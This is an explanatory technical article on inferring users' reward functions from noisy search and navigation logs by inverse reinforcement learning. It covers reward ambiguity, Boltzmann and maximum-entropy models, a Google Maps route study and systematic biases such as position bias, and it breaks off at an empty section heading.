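# Inferring Users' Reward Functions from Noisy Behaviour Logs Without Asking for Feedback

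## Behaviour logs, rewards and inverse reinforcement learning

Interaction logs from search engines, recommender systems and AI assistants record what users did and how the system responded, without any ratings from the users. A reward function assigns each situation or action a number that represents how good it is for the user. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring a reward function from behaviour. Early IRL work assumed that the behaviour was optimal, and the best-known applications involve experts such as skilled drivers. Rewards are harder to infer from ordinary users' behaviour because they hurry, misread, click on the wrong thing and change their minds, and few ever tell the operator whether they got what they wanted.

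A successful search and a failed one can leave identical logs. For example, a user types "dripping tap" into a search engine, opens the third result, goes back after eight seconds, types "change tap washer", looks at the new results and closes the browser. The first page may have shown that the washer was the cause, and a line in the new results may have explained the repair. Or nothing may have helped, and the user called a plumber.

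### The session as a Markov decision process

Li and de Rijke (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, proposed treating the user as an agent and the search engine as the environment. They wanted to infer the reward, which earlier work on search had fixed in advance, for example as the number of satisfied clicks.

A state is the situation the user faces, such as an empty search box, a list of results or an open page. An action is what the user does there, such as typing a query, clicking, going back or stopping. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. The search engine largely determines them, because it chooses which results follow a query. The user's policy is the probability of each action in each state, and it describes the user's behaviour but not the reasons for it.

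The reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, complete the model. States, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process (MDP). Formal definitions usually add a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state and action predict the next state as well as the whole history would, so the state must include any history that affects what happens next. For example, if people give up sooner after two failed queries, "looking at results" is too coarse a state, and the number of failed queries has to be added to it.

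The total value of a session is its discounted return,

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Suppose that each of the four steps before stopping costs the person with the tap 1 unit of effort, that stopping with an answer is worth 10, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Then a session that ends with an answer returns $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - 0.729 + 6.561$, or about 3.1. If the answer never came, the return is about −3.4. The difference between a good session and a bad one lies in a part of the state, whether the person now knows how to fix the tap, that exists only in the person's head.

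### From behaviour to reward

Reinforcement learning takes an MDP, including its reward, and looks for the policy with the highest expected return. IRL takes the MDP without its reward, along with observed behaviour, and looks for a reward that would explain that behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) originally posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", and gave two uses for it: acquiring a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Inferring rewards from user logs belongs with the second use, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates to revealed preference, the attempt in economics and psychology to infer what people prefer from what they choose.

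Behaviour cloning is a simpler method that copies behaviour by training a model to predict the action a person would take in each state. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes cloning as learning "how" an expert acts and IRL as learning "why". Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference with a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. Cloning might teach the robot to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. IRL might instead infer a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which the robot can apply at new junctions too.

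Much of the work on IRL in robotics concerns imitation, which does not require the right reward, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that IRL can infer what users want. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is a good result for a robot driver but close to useless for a search engine, because the operator wants to know what customers were looking for rather than build a machine that clicks on links as they do. Skalse and Abate note that for this purpose the inferred preferences have to match the real ones as faithfully as possible.

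### How a log differs from a demonstration

The usual input to IRL is a demonstration, which is behaviour recorded to show how a task should be done. An interaction log is also a sequence of states and actions, so the same algorithms can take it as input. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis on robots that learn from people, describes a user's browsing history as a demonstration from which a recommender could learn. But logs differ from demonstrations in how skilled the behaviour is, what its purpose was, whose behaviour it is, and how much the system itself shaped it.

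Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator performs optimally or nearly so. According to Bıyık, this is rarely true even of people who are trying to demonstrate something, because robots are awkward to steer and have many joints, and human attention is limited. People using a search engine have even less reason to perform well. For example, someone who opens the third result may have missed a better one above it.

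Users whose behaviour is logged are also not trying to demonstrate anything. A demonstrator and a researcher normally agree on the task beforehand, so the researcher only has to infer finer preferences, such as how fast to drive or how close to the kerb. In a log, the task itself is unknown. One advantage is that people who search for their own purposes are not performing for an audience. But the log also contains every interruption and passing curiosity, with nothing to distinguish them from the user's main task.

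A demonstration usually comes from one expert, or from several who share a goal, whereas a log pools the behaviour of all users. Li and de Rijke give the example of the query "panda", for which a child will probably click on a picture and an adult may prefer the encyclopaedia article. A measure based on clicks counts both as successes. A single reward function fitted to both groups may be indifferent between pictures and text, which describes neither the child nor the adult. More generally, Bıyık notes that a single reward function fails when the data come from people with different objectives, or from one person whose objectives vary, and models such data with a mixture of rewards.

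Finally, users can only choose from what the system shows them, and their behaviour can vary strongly with the display. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI-written summary above the results. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, against 15% for pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without.

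Those figures suggest that summaries make search worse if an algorithm counts clicks as a sign of a good outcome, but better if it counts stopping as a sign that the question was answered. The summaries may not have caused the difference, because Google did not show them at random. They appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words, compared with 8% of one- or two-word searches, and people who type whole questions may behave differently whatever the page looks like. In MDP terms, the state has to include what was on the screen, and even then the log covers only the combinations of query and display that the system produced.

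### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback consists of ratings, comparisons or corrections that users are asked to give. Implicit feedback consists of ordinary actions, such as clicking, copying or rephrasing, that may indicate satisfaction. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly describes explicit feedback as consciously given and directly usable by a reward model, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression, as needing interpretation first.

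*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies common kinds of feedback by whether the person intends to evaluate. Judging one piece of behaviour and choosing between two are both explicit feedback because the person does intend to evaluate. Pressing a robot's emergency stop is implicit feedback because the person wants to prevent an accident, and any information about their preferences is a side effect. According to the survey, emergency stops are too rare and provide too little information to be the only basis for a reward function. Much the same may be true when a user stops an AI assistant halfway through an answer.

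"Without actively collected feedback" therefore excludes star ratings, surveys, side-by-side comparisons, and labels that paid annotators add to a log afterwards. It also excludes thumbs-up buttons, since their only purpose is to ask for feedback, and active querying, as in Bıyık's work, where a robot picks two possible trajectories and asks a person which is better. Calibration is excluded too, though less obviously. The 2023 survey describes a method that learns rewards from people's facial reactions, but researchers must first give participants an incentive to pursue a known objective so that the learner can match reactions to rewards. That preparatory round collects feedback, even if it happens only once.

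That leaves everything people do for their own reasons, including clicks, reading time, copied text, reworded queries and departures. An unprompted "that's not what I meant" to an AI assistant also qualifies, because the user types it to get a better answer, not to grade the last one. The operator may also use its own records of what the system displayed, make assumptions about how people choose, and vary the system between users to see how behaviour changes. Researchers may compare an inferred reward with ratings afterwards, as long as no rating was used in the inference.

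One clear advantage of logs over ratings is their density. Bıyık points out that a comparison shows only that one trajectory was preferred to another, while a demonstration supplies an action at every step. A log also records an action at every step, and it accumulates without anyone asking users questions.

### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour, so even a perfect log of a perfectly rational user would not determine the user's reward function. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and it is now more commonly called reward ambiguity.

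Different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, even in a model with two states. Suppose a user is either on a results list or on an article, and at each step can choose to be on either one next. The user always chooses the article, opening it from the list and then staying on it. Let $\gamma = 0.5$. The table gives four reward functions that each make this behaviour optimal.

| Step | Original reward | Constant reward | Rescaled reward | Shaped reward |
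|---|---|---|---|---|
| List to article | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Article to article | 1 | 1 | 10 | −1 |
| List to list | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Article to list | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |

A constant reward makes every policy equally good, and therefore optimal. Gammelli and colleagues note the case where the reward is zero everywhere. Such rewards are uninformative, so Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the user's own. Multiplying every reward by ten also leaves the best action unchanged, so knowing which action is best doesn't determine the scale of the rewards.

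The last column is the troublesome one. It comes from potential shaping, which assigns each state an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the list has potential 0 and the article has potential 4. Opening the article now earns $1 + 0.5 \times 4 - 0 = 3$, and staying on it earns $1 + 0.5 \times 4 - 4 = -1$. Over a whole path, the extra terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, so every path from a given start shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. In either state, choosing the article beats choosing the list by exactly 1 unit of return under both the original reward and the shaped reward.

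Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that rescaling a reward function by a positive factor and potential-based shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that no other change does so in every environment. In a single environment, many more reward functions can give the same optimal policy, because they need only agree on which actions are best.

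*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sensibly treats ambiguity as harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the application at hand. By this test, shaping is harmless when comparing two ways of conducting a session from the same starting point, but not when finding out which moments served the user. The original reward gives each further step on the article a value of 1, while the shaped reward gives it a value of −1. An operator deciding whether long reading times are a good sign would therefore get opposite answers from the two rewards, even though both predict the same log.

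Errors in the user's choices remove some of the ambiguity. If the user chooses better options more often but not always, and the probability depends in a known way on how much better they are, then a constant reward predicts random choices and can be ruled out using the data. The ambiguity from reward shaping remains. Skalse and colleagues proved this for the two standard models of noisy choice, one of which underlies maximum-entropy IRL, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from small tables of states to much more general spaces.

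Redesigning the system exposes another ambiguity. Suppose that clicking on a certain link leads to a tutorial half the time and to a product page the other half. The user's behaviour depends only on the average reward for clicking. Awarding 1 for the tutorial and 0 for the product page gives an average of 0.5, and so does the reverse, and the user's later actions are the same under both. If the operator then changes the ranking so that the tutorial comes up nine times in ten, clicking is worth 0.9 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Wherever the transition probabilities change, one can pick any value for the action, and some reward function will fit the old behaviour perfectly and give the action that value under the new probabilities. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, which is a reasonable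 assumption here because users click on a link mainly to reach what it leads to.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to an additive constant. Search engines and assistants change often, so their logs may contain the variation this requires. The result assumes that people's choices follow a particular noise model and that what they want stays the same as the system changes.

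All of this assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, and real logs provide neither. The first question is therefore whether noisy, unskilled or biased behaviour can reveal a reward at all, and the second is whether it can do so without ratings. These need separate answers because the obvious remedy for poor behaviour data is to ask people questions. Bıyık added comparison questions when demonstrations proved unreliable, but an operator who has only a log cannot do that.

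## Random error: what noisy choices reveal

Suppose a search engine shows the same two results to many people, and 80% open result A while 20% open result B. When it shows B beside a third result, C, 60% open B and 40% open C. If all these people want the same thing and differ only in their mistakes, then they mistakenly pick C over B twice as often as they mistakenly pick B over A, which suggests that B and C are closer in value than A and B are.

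Boltzmann rationality makes this idea precise. It is the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the return that a user can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks better options. At $\beta = 0$ the user chooses at random, and as $\beta$ increases, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 100%. Every action has some probability, so one wrong click doesn't rule out the user's real reward, as it would if the method assumed optimal behaviour. Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) make a looser assumption of this kind in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, where they call the behaviour of people who use search engines and digital assistants "approximately rational".

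### Measuring strength of preference

With two options, the formula reduces to

$$\beta\,(Q_A - Q_B) = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

An 80–20 split gives $\ln 4$, or 1.39, and a 60–40 split gives $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. The preference for A over B is therefore about 3.4 times as strong as the preference for B over C. The two gaps add up to 1.79, so the formula predicts that 86% of people would choose A over C. An operator can test this prediction by showing people A and C together, without asking anyone for a rating.

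A user who never erred would choose result A over B and B over C every time, which reveals the order of the three results but not how much the user prefers one to another. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour leave the reward more ambiguous than comparisons with Boltzmann noise do.

The gaps between rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one link always leads to B, and another leads to A or C with equal probability. Knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C isn't enough to tell which link is better. But if C is worth 0, then B is worth 0.41 and A is worth 1.79 (with $\beta$ set to 1), so the uncertain link is worth 0.90 on average, more than twice as much as the certain one.

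Estimating gaps takes a lot of data. After 100 choices from each pair, the standard errors of the estimates 1.39 and 0.41 are about 0.25 and 0.20, so the gap between B and C could plausibly be anything from almost zero to twice the estimate. After 10,000 choices the standard errors are ten times smaller, which is one reason to try this on the logs of a large search engine. Gaps are also harder to estimate when users are very reliable, because if 99.9% of people choose A, the estimate depends on a handful of errors.

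### What kind of error this requires

The calculation requires the probability of an error to depend only on the gap in value. Suppose 20% of people tap the wrong result in every pair because their screens are small. Choices then split 80–20, and the formula gives a gap of 1.39 whether the better result saves the user ten seconds or an afternoon. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise do not reveal strength of preference, and that people's behaviour is rarely exactly Boltzmann-rational.

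Disagreement between users can also look like error. If 80% of people always prefer A and 20% always prefer B, nobody has made a mistake, and the split reflects the sizes of the two groups. The next section examines how consistent errors in one direction, such as habitually opening the top item, distort the inferred reward.

Even if users are exactly Boltzmann-rational, their choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the gap. An 80–20 split could come from either a careful user with a weak preference ($\beta = 1$ and a gap of 1.39) or a careless user with a strong one ($\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 13.9). Ratios such as 3.4 are still meaningful if $\beta$ was the same for both choices. Comparisons between groups are less safe. For example, if people choose more carelessly on phones than on computers, all their preferences will look weaker on phones.

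Knowing $\beta$ would fix the scale. Skalse and Abate proved that the only remaining ambiguities would be those from potential shaping and from uncertain outcomes.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Counting choices works for pairs of results that thousands of people have seen, but most sessions in a log are unique. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addresses this by describing each path through the MDP with a few features. The paths were taxi routes, and the features included the miles driven on each type of road and the number of each type of turn. For a search session, the features might be the number of queries and the number of pages opened.

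Let $f(\tau)$ be the list of feature totals for a path $\tau$, and let $\bar f$ be its average over the log. The method assumes that a path's reward is a weighted sum of its features, $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$, and looks for the weights $\theta$. The derivation begins by requiring the model's average features to match the observed ones:

$$\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f(\tau) = \bar f.$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, behaviours with the same feature averages earn the same average reward, whatever the weights. But many distributions over paths have the same averages. Suppose users open one, two or three pages per session, with an average of 11/7. The proportions of these sessions could be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. They could also be 5/7, 0 and 2/7, but the average gives no reason to believe that users never open exactly two pages.

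Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau)$, because it commits to nothing beyond the observed averages. To maximise entropy under the matching requirement, introduce one multiplier $\theta_k$ for each feature and another, $\mu$, to make the probabilities add up to 1:

$$L = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln P(\tau) + \theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \bar f\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

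Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\ln P(\tau) - 1 + \theta\cdot f(\tau) + \mu = 0$, and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau}\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau)).$$

In the example, $\theta = -\ln 2$, or −0.69. Each extra page halves a session's probability, which gives the proportions 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

The weights in this derivation are multipliers that enforce a constraint, and deriving them requires no assumption about what people want. They represent a reward only if the probability that people take a path really does grow exponentially with the path's reward. If so, the weight of −0.69 means that opening another page lowers a user's reward by 0.69. But sessions might be short because the first page usually answers the question, in which case the weight is negative because the search results are good,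 not because users dislike reading.

The remaining step is to find the weights. The average log-likelihood of the recorded paths is $\theta\cdot\bar f - \ln Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

$$\bar f - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,f(\tau),$$

the observed features minus the features that the current weights predict. Starting from $\theta = 0$, the three session lengths are equally likely and the predicted average is 2 pages. The observed average is 1.57, so the gradient is −0.43 and the weight falls. It stops falling at −0.69, where the two averages agree. The gradient raises the weight of anything that is more common in the log than predicted, so a common habit can earn a high reward whether or not it helps anyone.

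*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that the same procedure can also fit a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The argument from matching averages no longer applies, but the paper reports that the method still seems to work well in practice.

### Why the normalising sum is hard to compute

The sum $Z$ covers every path a user could have taken, including those nobody took. With five possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are $5^{20}$ paths, or about 95 trillion. The value of $Z$ changes whenever the weights do.

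Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by working backwards from the end. Let $Z_s$ be the total weight of all paths that start from state $s$. If each action leads to one known state $s'$, then

$$Z_s = \sum_a \exp(r(s,a))\,Z_{s'},$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for the action under the current weights. A forward pass then works out how often users would visit each state, which gives the predicted features. With 1,000 states, five actions and 20 steps, the backward pass adds up 100,000 terms instead of 95 trillion. But the algorithm has to repeat both passes for every update of the weights, and it needs a complete list of states and their transitions. A road map provides such a list. A search engine's states include the query and everything on the screen, so nobody could write them all down.

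The sum can also be infinite if users can revisit pages. Suppose every page offers two ways to carry on and each step reduces the reward by $c$. There are $2^n$ paths of $n$ steps, each with weight $e^{-cn}$, so the sum is finite only if $c$ is greater than $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this condition for road networks in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. In their experiments, training became unstable when the penalties for road segments came close to zero.

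Random outcomes cause a different problem, because the 2008 method treats luck partly as choice. It multiplies the exponential of a path's reward by the probability of the path's outcomes. Suppose one link always earns 5, while another earns 10 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. The first link has weight $e^5$, or about 148, and the second has weight $0.01e^{10} + 0.99$, or about 221. The method therefore predicts that about 60% of people will choose the second link, although its average reward is only 0.1.

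Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and other researchers introduced in 2010, corrects this by counting only the randomness in people's own choices. Gleave and Toyer derive its solution:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s)).$$

With these equations, fewer than 1% of people choose the long shot. The value $V(s)$ is a "soft" maximum, somewhat larger than the value of the best single option, and it accounts for the user's later noisy choices. Skalse and colleagues' definition of Boltzmann rationality leaves out that later noise, because its $Q$ assumes perfect choices from the next step onwards.

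The difference affects predictions even when the user's choices are the only source of randomness. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Applying the Boltzmann formula turn by turn gives 50% to the route that branches off on its own and 25% to each of the other two, only because of where the roads divide.

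### The same model in economics

Economists have used almost the same model, called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and explains the correspondence. In the economic model, people always choose what is best for them, but the researcher can't see part of their reward. The reward for an action is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a shock that only the chooser sees. If the shocks follow a bell-like distribution called the type 1 extreme value distribution, with scale $\sigma$, the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$. This is the formula from maximum causal entropy IRL with $\sigma$ in place of $1/\beta$.

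The two models fit a log equally well but can imply different ways to improve the system. For example, the operator might remove B in the earlier 80–20 split, where A is worth 1.39, B is worth 0 and $\beta = 1$. If the 20% who chose B did so by mistake, removing it raises the average value per user from 1.11 to 1.39. If they had their own reasons for choosing B, such as having already read A, removing it lowers the average from $\ln 5$, or 1.61, to 1.39.

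Economists usually want to predict how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried, such as a new tax, so they can't ignore reward ambiguity. They deal with it by fixing several things before looking at the data. The table lists the main ones that Rawat and Rust describe and what each would mean for a search log.

| Fixed in advance | Usual assumption | Meaning for a search log |
|---|---|---|
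| Discount factor | The researcher knows it | Users weigh later effort against present effort at a known rate |
| Beliefs | People know the true probabilities of what follows each action | Users know how the ranking will respond to a new query |
| Shocks | Extreme value distribution, independent from step to step | A hidden reason for one click has no bearing on the next |
| Anchor action | The researcher knows the reward for one action in every state | Leaving the site is worth a known amount |

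Fixing the anchor action's reward leaves as many unknown rewards as there are independent probabilities in the log. With five actions in a state, there are four of each. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but gives wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions about new situations. Setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability also always fits perfectly, but it gives no information about why people behave that way.

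Leaving is a natural anchor for online services. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of serial fiction, which sets the reward for giving up on a story to zero. This seems reasonable for a reader who loses interest, but it is much less reasonable for a search engine, because users leave both when they have found their answer and when they have given up looking. Setting the reward to zero in both cases would treat them as equally good, when the difference between them is what the operator most wants to measure.

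### Route choice in Google Maps

Driving suits these methods because the road network is mapped and each turn leads to a predictable place. Ziebart and colleagues fitted 22 features to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered. A model that chose the fastest route matched 72.4%, and one that applied the Boltzmann formula turn by turn matched 77.3%.

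Barnes and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, with a road network of about 200 million states. Their data came from two weeks of trips made with Google Maps navigation switched on. After removing trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, they used 110 million routes for training and 10 million from other dates for testing. A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly, which is a strict test because the average car trip covered about 100 road segments.

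The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. It matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide, while the learned reward matched 49.6%. Barnes and colleagues report this gain of about 7 percentage points as a relative gain of 15.9%. They also report a gain of 24.1% for mopeds and scooters, but that figure covers only nine metropolitan areas.

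Most of the improvement seems to come from a more detailed reward rather than from a better model of drivers' errors. In the nine areas, maximum-entropy IRL with a simple weighted sum of road features matched 45.2% of car trips. Adding a neural network and a separate reward for every road segment raised this to 50.1%. With the same detailed reward, the turn-by-turn Boltzmann model matched 49.9%, and a new hybrid matched 50.3%. The hybrid considers all routes over a limited number of steps and only the best route after that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, but the hybrid's lead of 0.2 percentage points over maximum-entropy IRL is weak evidence for this.

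The study shows that rewards inferred from ordinary behaviour can predict choices on new trips better than hand-tuned rules, but it is much weaker evidence that those rewards describe what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which merely cancelled the map's error. Barnes and colleagues also examined the segments in Spokane and Syracuse whose learned rewards were furthest from zero, and found problems with the map data there too. They acknowledge that their method will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' preferences.

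Even with a perfect map, matching routes would not determine the reward for each segment. Suppose a river divides a city, and someone changes the reward function by adding a three-minute penalty to every northbound bridge crossing and a three-minute bonus to every southbound one. All routes from the south bank to the north bank get the same net penalty, all routes in the other direction get the same net bonus, and routes that start and end on the same bank have the same total as before, so the best route for every trip is unchanged. This is potential shaping again, and an engineer trying to learn how much drivers dislike a particular bridge could get a different answer from each version of the reward function.

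Google's data collection also limits what a match means, because all the drivers had navigation switched on and many were presumably following directions from Google Maps. The learned reward may therefore partly reproduce Google's earlier recommendations. Barnes and colleagues describe the gain as an improvement in "route quality", but their test measures agreement with the routes people drove, not whether another route would have suited them better.

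The drivers had also told Google Maps where they were going, which left only their choice of route to explain. A search engine receives a query instead, and someone who types "dripping tap" may want to repair the tap, find a plumber or work out how much water the drip is wasting.

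## Systematic error: when the assumed model of the user is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between how people choose and how the inference method assumes they choose. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them. Many human errors don't follow this pattern. People may make the same mistake every time, whatever is at stake, and more data then increases an algorithm's confidence in the wrong reward. The table shows what an algorithm that allows only for Boltzmann errors might infer about someone with a dripping tap.

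| Cause of the error | Behaviour | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Sometimes opens the worse of two similar results | The results are close in value, which is correct |
| Myopia | Reads a quick tip and skips the longer guide that would have fixed the tap | The guide is worth little |
| False belief | Gives up because another query seems hopeless | The answer is worth little |
| Habit | Always opens pages from a familiar site | The familiar site has the best pages |
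| Position bias | Opens whatever is at the top | The top result is the best |

A user's false beliefs can greatly distort the inferred reward. Suppose another query takes 2 units of effort and has a 50% chance of finding the answer. A rational user who knows these odds and stops must value the answer at less than 4 units. But a user who thinks the chance is only 10% would stop even if the answer were worth 19. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that people know the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

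### Position bias

Suppose that users prefer result A to result B by 80% to 20%, but that 30% of all clicks go to whatever is on top, regardless of what it is. When A is on top, it gets those 30% and four fifths of the rest:

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.86.$$

When B is on top, A's share is only $0.70 \times 0.80 = 0.56$. Putting these shares into the Boltzmann formula gives two very different preferences.

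| Display | A's share of clicks | Inferred preference for A (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| A on top | 86% | 1.82 |
| B on top | 56% | 0.24 |
| No position bias | 80% | 1.39 |

The users want the same thing throughout, but their preference for A looks about 7.5 times as strong when A is on top. Collecting more clicks doesn't help. Suppose the operator always shows A on top and initially considers preference strengths of 1.39 and 1.82 equally likely. If A gets 860 of the next 1,000 clicks, the Boltzmann formula favours 1.82, the wrong value, by about 200,000 to 1.

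Showing the results in both orders equally often doesn't remove the error either if the operator pools the clicks. A's overall share would be 71%, which gives log-odds of 0.90. The operator has to compare the two orders. Moving A from the bottom to the top raises its share by 30 percentage points, which is the size of the bias, and dividing A's share at the bottom, 0.56, by the remaining 0.70 recovers the 80%. If A had always been on top, the log would contain only the 86%, which could also come from users who have no preference, click the top result automatically 72% of the time, and split their other clicks evenly.

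This correction still depends on the right model of the bias. Suppose the operator instead assumes that the top position adds a fixed bonus to a result's value. A preference of 1.03 and a bonus of 0.79 then fit both shares exactly, and the operator underestimates the preference. The operator can distinguish the two models by testing other pairs of results. If two results are equally good, swapping them changes each one's share by 30 points under the first model and by 37 under the second.

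Opening the top result can also be reasonable, because search engines usually put good results there. Any users who open it for that reason would presumably stop if the ranking got worse, while users who click from habit would continue.

### What a known bias reveals

Nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check whether an algorithm has inferred it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated users whose rewards and biases they had chosen themselves. They started from the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state for a perfectly rational user:

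$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big).$$

They then changed one part of the equation at a time.

| Part of the equation | Simulated biases |
|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Boltzmann noise |
| Transition probabilities | Overestimating one's control over events; optimism or pessimism about outcomes |
| Reward | Diminishing sensitivity to large gains and losses, with extra weight on losses |
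| Adding present and future reward | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting and planning ahead | Heavier discounting, hyperbolic discounting, or looking only a few steps ahead |

Position bias was not among the biases tested. The simulated users acted in 20 small random MDPs, a 5×5 grid and a driving simulator. In the random MDPs and the grid, an algorithm that knew the user's bias started with a list of candidate rewards, watched the user, and calculated the exact updated probability of each reward. In the driving simulator, it had to approximate these probabilities.

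Chan and colleagues found that every bias they tested, except the one about gains and losses, had at least one strength at which inference in the random MDPs was more accurate than for a rational user. They had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. They compared the best setting of each bias with rationality, and many other settings made inference worse, so the result doesn't mean that irrational people are generally easier to understand.

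The grid shows how a user's bias can help an algorithm infer rewards. It has a hole with a 10-point penalty and two squares with rewards. One reward is worth 4, and the other, which is closer, is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational user goes round the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so no amount of rational behaviour would reveal what the smaller reward is worth. A myopic user who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and heads for the larger one if it is worth nothing. An algorithm that knows about the myopia can therefore infer the smaller reward's value from this user's route.

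In the driving simulator, the driver had to merge into traffic under one of four candidate rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about which was the true one. The behaviour of a driver who planned only three steps ahead varied more with the reward, and observing it raised the probability of the true reward, on average, from 25% to the equivalent of about 50%.

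The advantage disappears if the algorithm doesn't know about the bias. Suppose a user in the grid sees at most four steps ahead, goes to the reward at the bottom and never notices a much larger one at the top. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the two rewards are close, because a Boltzmann-rational user would be unlikely to choose the bottom one if it were much smaller. Similarly, a search user who reads only the first screen could appear to value a quick tip almost as highly as the full repair guide further down.

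In the random MDPs and the driving simulator, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced accuracy by much more than accuracy differed between correctly modelled biases. The results were sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial probabilities. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do better than the Boltzmann assumption. So was modelling a short planning horizon as excessive discounting of the future, or the reverse. This is encouraging for inference from logs, where an operator might at best know that many users are short-sighted. However, each simulated user had only one bias, and real users have several.

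### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

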